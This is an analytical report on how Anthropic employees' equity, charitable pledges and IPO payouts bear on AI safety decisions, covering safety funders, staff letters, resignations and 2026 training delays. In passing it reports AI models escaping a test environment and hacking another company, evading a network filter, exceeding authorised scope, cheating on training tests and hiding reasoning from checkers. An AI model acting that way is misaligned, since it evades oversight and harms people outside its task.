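But people also give for other reasons. An employee may donate because her colleagues do, or because she enjoys being generous, and neither reason depends much on the final sum. Charities may also use a second billion dollars less effectively than the first. In either case, donors would worry less about a fall in the share price than the calculation suggests.

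A donor who wants to help strangers also has a reason to care about strangers whom Anthropic's models might harm. Suppose the March 2024 employee has pledged 50,000 shares, which the match raises to 200,000 shares worth $16.6 million at the IPO price. Suppose also that delaying a model would lower the share price by 5 per cent until the charity sells, which would cost the charity $830,000. If the charity saves one life for every $5,000, it would save 166 fewer lives. She should still support the delay if she expects it to save more than 166 lives. An employee who cared only about her own wealth would have no reason to make this comparison.

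An employee who has promised her shares to charity might still weigh the money against the danger of the model badly. She can easily count the money but can only guess at the danger, and colleagues would probably give her plenty of arguments that it is small. A charitable motive could also make her less suspicious of her own judgement, since most people know to distrust themselves when they stand to gain personally but may be less careful when the money would buy malaria nets.

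On balance, a pledge to give shares away changes the conflict of interest more than it reduces it. The pledge makes greed a less likely explanation for a donor's decisions, but it gives outsiders little reason to think she has stopped caring about Anthropic's value.

Staff as a whole have also pledged only a small part of their equity, so even if pledging changes the donors' motives, employees still stand to keep most of the money. TechCrunch estimated the pledged shares at about $23 billion, or roughly 240 million shares at about $95 each. That is less than a tenth of the 2.8 billion options and restricted stock units that staff held at the end of September.

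### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would put 5 per cent of its shares, nearly 850 million, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund might give to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers whose jobs AI affects. Its first announced commitment is $200 million to study AI's effect on workers. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

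The board may add another 2 per cent of Anthropic's shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent. The next threshold is a share price of $124.50. If the price rose from $83 to $124.50 and the board added the shares, the fund's stake would grow from 5 to 7 per cent, and its value from about $70 billion to about $147 billion. The fund would therefore gain proportionally more from growth than an ordinary shareholder.

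The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares remain under Anthropic's control until the fund spends or donates them. When it announced the plan, Anthropic had not explained how it would govern the fund. If the board controls it, even a director who owns no shares would have a reason to want a higher share price, because she would have more money to spend on the public good. The directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects would have this reason too.

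### The $156 billion projection

The largest published estimate of this giving is about $156 billion, from UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report. It projects the shares' value if everyone keeps their promises and the price stays near $95. It excludes the founders' pledges, which KSL values at $112 billion at the IPO price. Calculating from the founders' share counts in the prospectus gives almost the same amount for those pledges.

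The middle column below contains TechCrunch's estimates. The other amounts apply different prices to the same number of shares.

| Source of the money | At $83 | At $95 | At $41.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $80 billion | $35 billion |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | $23 billion | $10 billion |
| Anthropic's match | $46 billion | $53 billion | $23 billion |
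| Total | $136 billion | $156 billion | $68 billion |
| Founders' pledges, counted separately | $113 billion | $129 billion | $56 billion |

Nearly half of the $156 billion depends on employees keeping their pledges, since Anthropic owes the match only when they donate. The company expects to add about $2.30 for every dollar of shares they pledge, which implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares come from staff who qualify for the three-for-one match. If employees didn't donate a quarter of what they pledged, the total would fall by about $19 billion.

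Longterm Wiki claimed in February that employees had committed $20 billion to $40 billion to donor-advised funds. That looks too high if it counts only their own shares. At that month's price of $25.91, the shares in TechCrunch's estimate were worth about $6 billion. With the company's match, the total would have been about $21 billion, so the claim may include the match.

### Where the money may go

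Nobody appears to have published a list of the charities Anthropic's staff support, so most of the evidence is about what people expect. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where a donation does the most good. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* also predicts that AI listings will bring the movement a great deal of money.

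Anthropic's staff have close ties to the effective altruism movement. Two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, have publicly pledged to give at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

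These donors may spread their money widely. Employees who follow GiveWell's research-based charity recommendations would help pay for malaria medicines, bed nets and children's vaccines. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that groups working on wild animals and other neglected causes are also preparing for donations. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, has arranged a larger supply of the mobile phones that recipients need to get the money.

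Depending on these donors creates little conflict of interest for a malaria charity but a greater one for safety organisations, because people rely on safety organisations to judge whether Anthropic's models are safe.

### Will safety organisations criticise their donors?

Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and says these reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy and is married to Daniela Amodei, acknowledged on LessWrong that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might become reviewers. Such a nonprofit might lose donations if Anthropic's share price fell, even if it owned no shares itself.

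Suppose a safety organisation spends $10 million a year and receives $6 million of it in shares from Anthropic's staff. If the share price halved and the donors gave the same number of shares, the organisation would lose $3 million, or 30 per cent of its budget. It could protect itself by selling shares as soon as it received them and saving enough to cover a bad year. But those savings would soon run out if donors stopped giving because they disliked its latest report.

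Safety groups differ in how they handle this risk:

- METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It says it is usually much stricter than this, and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality.
- Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI labs.
- The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on gifts from lab employees in March 2026.

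METR's stated rule would still allow a gift from an Anthropic engineer it does not work with, although its stricter practice might not. Such rules are also harder to apply when money comes through an intermediary. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, now invites outside donors to contribute to shared funds for particular causes. An evaluator that refused a gift from an Anthropic executive might therefore receive some of that person's money through a grant, perhaps without knowing it.

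Coefficient Giving's main donors had a similar conflict. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. According to a spokesperson, they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. If the nonprofit still holds the shares, though, the amount it can give away depends on Anthropic's value.

Donors can weaken criticism even if no organisation changes its views. If employees mostly fund groups they agree with, those groups can hire more people and publish more, while harsher critics stay small. Transformer expects groups that evaluate models or do technical safety research to benefit most. It thinks PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and MIRI will probably receive little.

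Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She is a disappointed applicant, and the funder could also have rejected PauseAI because it thinks the campaign won't work. There appears to be no documented case of a safety organisation softening its criticism of Anthropic to keep a donor. Such a case would be hard to find, since an organisation can choose to study something else.

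Journalists who cover these conflicts of interest may have one too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. Its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, does not accept corporate money from frontier AI developers or personal donations from their employees.

Safety organisations could reduce their dependence by finding donors with no connection to AI companies. Coefficient Giving has called for more funders in the field to "correct our blind spots". But if the new money comes mainly from Anthropic's staff, the field would gain many donors who share an employer and often a view of how to make AI safe.

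### Donations at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees have less freedom to give shares away, because a private company's usual limits on who can buy its shares generally apply to gifts too. OpenAI does not appear to have published its rules for such gifts, and there is no public sign that it matches employees' gifts as Anthropic does.

The OpenAI Foundation holds most of the charitable money tied to OpenAI's value, through its stake of about 26 per cent. Anthropic says roughly 20 per cent of its own shares will serve public purposes, counting the founders' pledges, the staff programme and its new fund. Charities therefore have a large interest in both companies' success, but they mostly depend on the Foundation's directors for money from OpenAI, while many will depend on individual employees for money from Anthropic. A safety group that criticised OpenAI might lose one very large potential donor. If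 it criticised Anthropic, some employees might stop giving while others who agreed with the criticism gave more.

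## Do staff with large stakes still press for caution?

Staff can show what they care about more directly by asking for caution that might lower the share price than by pledging shares. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including several of Anthropic's founders, asked the US government to help build ways of slowing AI development. In September a researcher left Anthropic two months before his first shares there would have vested. Large holdings evidently don't keep everyone quiet, but most of these people risked little money, and the researcher is the only one known to have given any up.

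### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026), appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to set the pace of that work.

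The letter's signatories did not ask any company to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argues that this was deliberate, so that people who only wanted the option of slowing down later could also sign. Some signatories wanted more. A safety researcher at Anthropic wrote in September, in a post archived by The Code, that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the intent of the letter.

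*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as it stood on the first day, with 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison gives a total of 1,324 a few days later, and the list eventually reached 1,386.

The signatories with very large holdings included at least four of Anthropic's seven founders: Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion at the IPO price. Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned from OpenAI in protest at Altman's dismissal and was now its chief scientist, also signed. So did recruiters and account executives, whose jobs depend on the company growing.

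### What it cost to sign

Most signatories risked very little. Anthropic endorsed the letter the day it came out, so an employee who signed was publicly agreeing with her chief executive. OpenAI also supported it, though Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes a cautious statement that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

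Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, or 24 per cent, withheld their names. Some may have feared trouble at work and others wanted to avoid publicity. Anonymity was more common on the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which criticised the companies directly. The Hill reported that six of its 13 signatories were anonymous.

Employees signed in greater numbers where management was keener. thezvi quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

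| Company | Signatures | Share of staff | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Endorsed the letter; its chief executive signed |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Endorsed the letter |
| Google | 199 | 1.9% | Made a general statement about developing AI safely |

The percentage for Google is probably too high, because the signatories came from across the company, while the headcount of about 10,000 seems to cover only its AI lab, DeepMind. Meta declined to comment on the letter (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), and only about 60 of its employees signed. This pattern suggests that management's approval encouraged people to sign. However, Anthropic also has more staff who joined to work on safety, and they might have signed regardless of what Amodei thought.

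### Would an industry-wide slowdown be free?

A sceptic could say that the signatories asked for caution that wouldn't hurt them, because their rivals would have to slow down too. The letter cites competition as the reason no company can slow down alone, and Axios compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing although both would prefer that neither did.

Suppose an Anthropic employee holds $5 million in shares. The values below are invented:

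| | Rivals carry on | Rivals slow down too |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic carries on | $5 million | $5.5 million |
| Anthropic slows down | $3 million | $4.5 million |

If Anthropic slows down alone, it loses customers and the employee in this example loses $2 million. If every lab slows down, she loses $500,000, because investors expect the whole industry to grow more slowly. The sceptic is right that she is asking for the cheaper kind of caution, but it would still cost her money. If she cared only about money, she would prefer that every lab keep racing. She has reason to want an agreement to slow down together only if she values the extra safety at more than $500,000.

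The true cost could be higher or lower. An agreed slowdown might let the companies spend less on computing and protect them from new competitors, which could raise their value. But investors valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion because they expected it to grow very fast, and a credible slowdown would threaten that growth.

A single signature adds almost nothing to the chance of a slowdown. If the whole letter made a global slowdown 1 percentage point more likely, it would cost the employee $5,000 on average. Her signature, one of 1,134, would account for about $4 of that. An employee who cared a great deal about her shares and only slightly about safety could therefore have signed.

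The letter is good evidence that hundreds of people with equity are worried about the speed of AI research, but it shows little about how much money they would give up to slow it down. A letter asking their own company to slow down alone would be better evidence of that, but none seems to have attracted comparable support. Because 867 of the first signatories gave their names, a researcher could look up when they joined their companies. If early employees signed as often as recent hires in similar jobs, their larger holdings probably didn't deter many of them.

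### Comparison with OpenAI's 2023 letter and protests at Google

| Letter | Share of staff | Demand | Threat | Response | Could staff sell their shares freely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | At least 91% | The board resigns and Altman returns | To leave for Microsoft | Altman returned under a new board | No; a share sale was pending |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI | The US government supports work on tools to pace AI | None | Both companies endorsed it | Not at Anthropic or OpenAI |
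| Google, 2018 | Just under 5% | Google ends a military contract | None | Google did not renew the contract | Yes |
| Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | Unclear | Both companies refuse certain military uses | None | OpenAI made its own deal with the military | At Google, but not at OpenAI |

About 350 OpenAI employees signed the 2026 letter, half as many as had demanded Altman's return in 2023, although the company had grown more than tenfold. This is weak evidence that staff will fight for their money but not for safety, because the two letters needed different kinds of support. The 2023 letter threatened resignations, which works only if most of the staff join in, whereas the 2026 letter made a request to a government, which benefits more from well-known names. Thezvi thinks the organisers of the 2026 letter concentrated on senior people. In 2023 everyone's job was also in danger, and staff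 had only days to act.

The signatories of the 2026 letter made no threat, which is more informative than how many people signed. OpenAI's staff had defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave together. The 2026 signatories could have refused to work on automated AI research until the companies agreed to pace it, but they didn't. Their shares may have been one reason. They may also have seen no need to threaten employers who agreed with them, or have worried that a walkout at one lab would only help the others. Microsoft had also offered jobs to OpenAI's staff in 2023, but no rival was offering work to people who wanted to go slower.

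In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. About 4,000 of its roughly 85,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract.

Google's employees had shares they could sell on the stock market at any time, so they weren't waiting for a payout that a dispute might delay. But the contract was tiny compared with Google's annual revenue of more than $100 billion, and losing it would barely affect the share price, so we can't tell from the protest whether staff with saleable shares would accept a large loss. The protest does show that under 5 per cent of a workforce can change a company's policy without threatening to leave, at least when the change costs the company little.

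In February 2026 the US defence department was pressing Anthropic to lift its limits on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Several hundred Google employees, and a smaller number at OpenAI, signed a letter urging their own leaders to keep the same limits, which meant siding with a competitor and turning down military work. Within days OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, which it said preserved similar limits.

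These letters are weak evidence that being able to sell shares makes staff bolder. Most people who signed the February letter could sell their shares, but mainly because Google has many times more employees than OpenAI. In July, the proportion of staff who signed was lowest at Google, where shares were easiest to sell, and highest at Anthropic, where staff were waiting for a listing. How easily staff can sell may still matter, but the subject of the letter and management's attitude seem to have mattered more.

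### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, six weeks after signing "Pacing the Frontier". In posts on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. He called for the companies to coordinate and suggested that they might need to stop improving their models for a while, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He also urged other researchers to think about what they were building.

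The whistleblower had been at Anthropic for four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that staff must stay for six months before any of their stock vests, so his first shares would have vested in about November, the month Anthropic went public. When he left, Anthropic was aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Fortune (2026).

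Nobody has published the size of Coxon's grant. If he received the median equity for an Anthropic engineer, about $280,000 a year, six months' work would have earned him $140,000 of stock. That stock would have been worth nearly $200,000 at the IPO price, assuming Anthropic had priced his grant at the May share price of $58.90. A researcher hired from OpenAI probably received far more. Coxon also gave up the later instalments, but he would have had to work for those, and another employer might pay him as much. The first instalment is therefore the best measure of what he lost by leaving in September rather than November.

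Coxon could probably afford to leave, perhaps partly because he still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had spent most of the previous three years. If he received the company's 2025 average of $1.5 million a year in stock, he would have earned about $4 million there, before any rise in the share price. OpenAI had bought back shares from current and former staff in August, though there is no report that he sold any.

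Coxon said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but because he still held OpenAI shares, he might have gained from damaging Anthropic, its main rival. However, he attacked both companies and wanted both to slow down, which would be unlikely to raise the value of OpenAI's stock.

He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make it "cut corners" in future. This is hard to reconcile with his public claim that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he thinks racing is irresponsible however carefully each company runs its tests. It also means that he was not exposing misconduct, so he would have had little to report under whistleblower laws.

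Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk than Coxon when he left OpenAI in 2024, because he stood to lose most of his family's wealth. But Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end, whereas Coxon's loss was certain. Mills contrasts Coxon with other researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. They may have been just as worried as Coxon, but waiting made it harder for anyone else to tell.

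### Agreeing in public while staying

Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. He also put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

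Hubinger contradicted Anthropic's image as the careful lab two months before the company sold shares to the public. That took more courage than signing a letter his chief executive had also signed. There are no reports that Anthropic punished him, though. If he expected the company to tolerate criticism, he may not have thought he was risking his job or unvested shares.

Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of surviving, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Suppose he meant one percentage point and owns $5 million in shares. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. By that standard, cutting one person's risk of death by a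 percentage point is worth $130,000. Someone who would give up $5 million for that reduction either has little use for more money or also values the reduced risk to everyone else.

Thomas asked nothing of his employer and gave nothing up by writing this, since nobody can sell him an extra percentage point in the chance of survival. He was predicting what he would do in a hypothetical choice, and people often get such predictions wrong. But he wrote under his own name where his colleagues could read it, so it would be awkward for him to argue later that a safety measure hurt shareholders too much.

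### The doubts that Axios reported in November

On November 24, five days after Anthropic's listing, staff concerns at Anthropic and OpenAI became public again. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who worried that models were learning to cheat on the tests used to train them, and that the most advanced ones were hiding their reasoning from the people checking it.

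Some employees wanted the companies to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. These requests would cost the companies much more than the one in July. A company that withholds a model gets no sales revenue from it, and rivals that carry on can take its customers. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that employees at both companies also feared their executives would put profit first, and that some thought the executives had become "out of touch" with the danger.

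An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, but that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anthropic's point about internal models is fair, since OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release, but it is not an argument against stopping training.

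The sources risked their jobs and unvested shares if their employers identified them. Anthropic's staff also stood to lose money if the report lowered the share price, because they could not sell more than a tenth of their holdings until early 2027. Someone with $5 million in vested shares who had already sold the permitted tenth would lose $450,000 if the price fell by 10 per cent. The shares fell below the IPO price before trading opened that morning, but they had already been sliding, and were back at about $90 three days later.

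Because the sources were anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether they held $50,000 or $50 million in shares, or whether all of them were employees. Two dozen people are also a tiny fraction of the two companies' combined staff of around 15,000. The report shows that some insiders wanted their own company to make a large sacrifice, but not how common that view is among people with a lot to lose.

### Hiring people who could accept losing everything

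Anthropic tries to find out before hiring people whether money would keep them from supporting caution. Interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would react if Anthropic gave up developing AI because it was too dangerous, making its shares worthless. The Free Press Journal took this from Fortune, which cited Axios. It also mentions an unverified post on Blind, a forum for employees, in which an anonymous candidate wrote that they would not be happy with that outcome.

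The question works only if people answer honestly, and it becomes less reliable as the shares become more valuable. Suppose 100 people apply, of whom 50 could accept losing everything and another 30 pretend they could. The interviewers pass 80 people, 63 per cent of whom were sincere. Now suppose the shares rise so much that another 100 people apply for the money, and 60 of them pretend. The interviewers then pass 140 people, only 36 per cent of whom were sincere.

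Anthropic may have faced a similar problem. Its workforce grew more than fivefold in under two years while its share price rose more than tenfold, so most of its staff joined when the financial appeal of working there was rising quickly. Even those who answered sincerely were imagining losing shares they did not yet own, and they may feel differently after their wealth has grown for three years.

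The question also tests for only one kind of caution, the ability to accept a decision to stop that the company's leaders have already made. Someone could answer yes and still never challenge those leaders for being reckless. To find out whether a candidate would challenge them, an interviewer would have to ask what she would do if Anthropic kept going when she thought it should stop.

Coxon presumably gave a satisfactory answer and left within four months. If the people least attached to their shares resign soonest, those who remain will on average be somewhat more attached to theirs, however well Anthropic hires. One resignation can't show that this is happening, but it is a reason not to rely on hiring for mission as a permanent safeguard.

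### The argument over Anthropic's culture

Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that three former employees and two other people who know Anthropic well believe its growth has sometimes made it hard to keep a culture of putting safety first. The founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of their early recruits came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists.

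Some of that community has now turned against the company. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler never worked at Anthropic, so his remark serves more as evidence of its reputation than of how it works internally.

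An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful, and that it remained true to its vision. This reply does not answer the former employees' point that Anthropic's aims had become harder to maintain in a much larger company.

Equity is only one possible cause of the change the critics describe. A company that hires thousands of people in two years needs salespeople, lawyers and product managers, and most of them will care less about AI safety than a small group of safety researchers did, even if none owns a share. The critics may also have changed more than Anthropic. By the summer of 2026 AI was doing much of the work of building AI, and people who had tolerated a careful company developing weaker models could reasonably object to it developing stronger ones.

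Anthropic could investigate this with an anonymous survey asking staff whether they would support delaying a model if the share price fell by half. It could then compare the answers of people who do similar work and joined at about the same time but have different amounts of equity. If those with more equity were no less willing to accept a delay, the company's growth would explain the change in culture better than its employees' wealth.

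## Does the prospect of a payday make a lab less cautious?

A payout for staff gives a lab's leaders a reason to avoid anything that would slow its growth. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays in 2026 while they were selling shares or preparing to. Nobody appears to have published evidence that staff payouts influenced those decisions either way. Most of the delays were short, and both labs would have faced strong pressure to hurry even if no employee had owned shares.

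### How stock pay could discourage delay

Suppose a lab offers an engineer $1 million in restricted stock units that vest in equal parts at the end of each of the next four years. A rival offers her $1.5 million in cash over the same period. If she expects the lab's share price to rise 40 per cent a year, she expects about $2.5 million from the shares and takes them. If she expects it to rise 10 per cent a year, she expects only about $1.3 million from them and takes the cash.

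A long safety delay could lower an employee's expected payout enough that the lab would have to offer her more shares, which would reduce everyone else's stake, or more cash. If the lab was about to go public, it might also get a lower price for its shares or have to postpone the listing. A chief executive could therefore hesitate to delay a model even if he cared nothing about his own fortune.

Caution can also help a lab recruit. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic makes a similar claim in its prospectus and warns that drifting from its mission could damage its culture. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points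 out that some candidates may praise these practices only because they want the job. Still, a lab that depends on safety-minded researchers could lose them by looking reckless, even if its share price was rising.

### Pressures that don't depend on employee shares

Anthropic has committed to buying about $895 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). One supplier, SpaceXAI, will charge it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company owes much of this money whether or not it has a new model to sell.

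Customers also affect how cautious a lab is. Five of them provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and any of them could move to a competitor with a better model. In September, Amodei (2026) himself warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives".

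Investors have less influence over Anthropic than these figures suggest. Public shareholders have little voting power, and the company doesn't urgently need their money. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to thezvi, and its IPO added roughly $79 billion. OpenAI still raises money privately, so its investors can more easily make funding conditional on fast growth.

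All of this makes it hard to blame a rushed decision on staff payouts. Two kinds of evidence would help, but neither has come to light: a board paper that weighed a delay against keeping staff, and a release that a lab brought forward so that it came before a share sale, when nothing else had changed.

### February: Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In a new safety policy in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its rivals pressed ahead.

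Anthropic lost some trust by dropping the promise but freed itself from an obligation that could have become extremely expensive. At the time it was raising $30 billion and arranging for staff to sell up to $6 billion of shares, and the buyers might have worried about a company that had promised to stop regardless of its rivals. But Kaplan's reason leads to the same decision. A lab that stops alone loses its lead, which is bad for shareholders and may also reduce its influence over how others build AI. The timing doesn't show how much each motive mattered, and there is no public sign that anyone at Anthropic discussed the staff sale while rewriting the policy.

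During the same months, Anthropic held back a powerful model called Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that the delay lasted from February to June and had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). Staff sold shares in April, so a company trying to maximise their payout might have released Mythos sooner. However, the delay did them little visible harm. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, and its share price more than doubled between February and May. Amodei's claim is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will give up part of a lead while it is growing very fast, but not that it would do so if its share price were falling.

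### June: two warnings and two listings

On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed for an IPO. Three days later, it warned that AI might soon improve itself without human help and said the world needed a way to slow or pause development. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's leaders published a similar warning less than a week later and announced their own filing the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies also released their most powerful models yet and offered developers free tools in the same two weeks.

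The warnings required little sacrifice from the companies because neither offered to slow down alone. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did so "a pledge that never has to be kept".

Both labs' talk of losing control of AI could have been meant to advertise how powerful their products were about to become, but it could also frighten investors, and a company preparing to sell shares has to disclose serious risks anyway. In September, some sceptics told reporters that the labs had financial reasons to delay their listings, because computing was so expensive. If a financial motive can explain both rushing to list and waiting, neither choice is much evidence of one.

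### August and September: OpenAI stops training and shelves a model

OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face, Axios reported in August. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 20, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and told the Associated Press it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

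Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns.

Shelving a finished model costs more than delaying the training of a future one, because the company loses sales it could have made within weeks. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, barely higher than two months before and almost 20 per cent, or about $1 billion a month, below its target. The Journal attributed the shortfall to the lukewarm reception of the next model, GPT-6.2, so the shelved release may explain only a small part of it.

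These decisions fit poorly with the idea that payouts override caution at OpenAI. The company bought back about $7 billion of shares from staff in the same month as its first pause. In September it was looking for investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and withdrawing its next model was unlikely to attract them. The researchers who objected presumably owned shares as well.

OpenAI could have had a selfish reason for caution, though. Its agents had already broken into another company, and a second attack, this time by a model it had sold to the public, could have hurt its valuation far more than a missed release. Shareholders and safety researchers can want the same thing after a public accident, but their interests are more likely to conflict when a danger is still uncertain and outsiders don't know about it.

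### October and November: Anthropic delays training around its IPO

Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it had "recently" put off training a new base model "for more than a month". It wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that training of the next model would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. Tech Trenches treats these as one delay, which seems likely given the similar length and purpose.

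*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model to make later ones more capable.

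Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, because only a few months often separate the leading American labs. A rough calculation gives an upper limit on what the delay would cost an employee. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter. If growth continued at that rate and the delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, revenue on any later date would be about 16 per cent lower than without the delay. If the share price fell by the same percentage, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose about $800,000. The real cost is probably much lower, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models.

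If the two delays are the same, Anthropic chose to slow down when thousands of its employees were weeks away from their first chance to sell shares on a stock market. That would be the clearest case of a lab accepting a delay just before a payday. But a model that starts training in January won't bring in revenue until later in 2027, when long-serving staff may already have sold many of their shares. Anthropic also released new versions of two models, Fable and Mythos, ten days before the IPO. A company that wanted to look careful without hurting its listing might have made the same choices.

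Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check the original start date or see when training begins, but still believes Anthropic delayed something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety and returns

Anthropic warned investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if this hurt shareholders in the near term, according to NDTV Profit. It also said safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Employees who own shares received the same warning, so they can hardly claim that Anthropic misled them if caution later costs them money.

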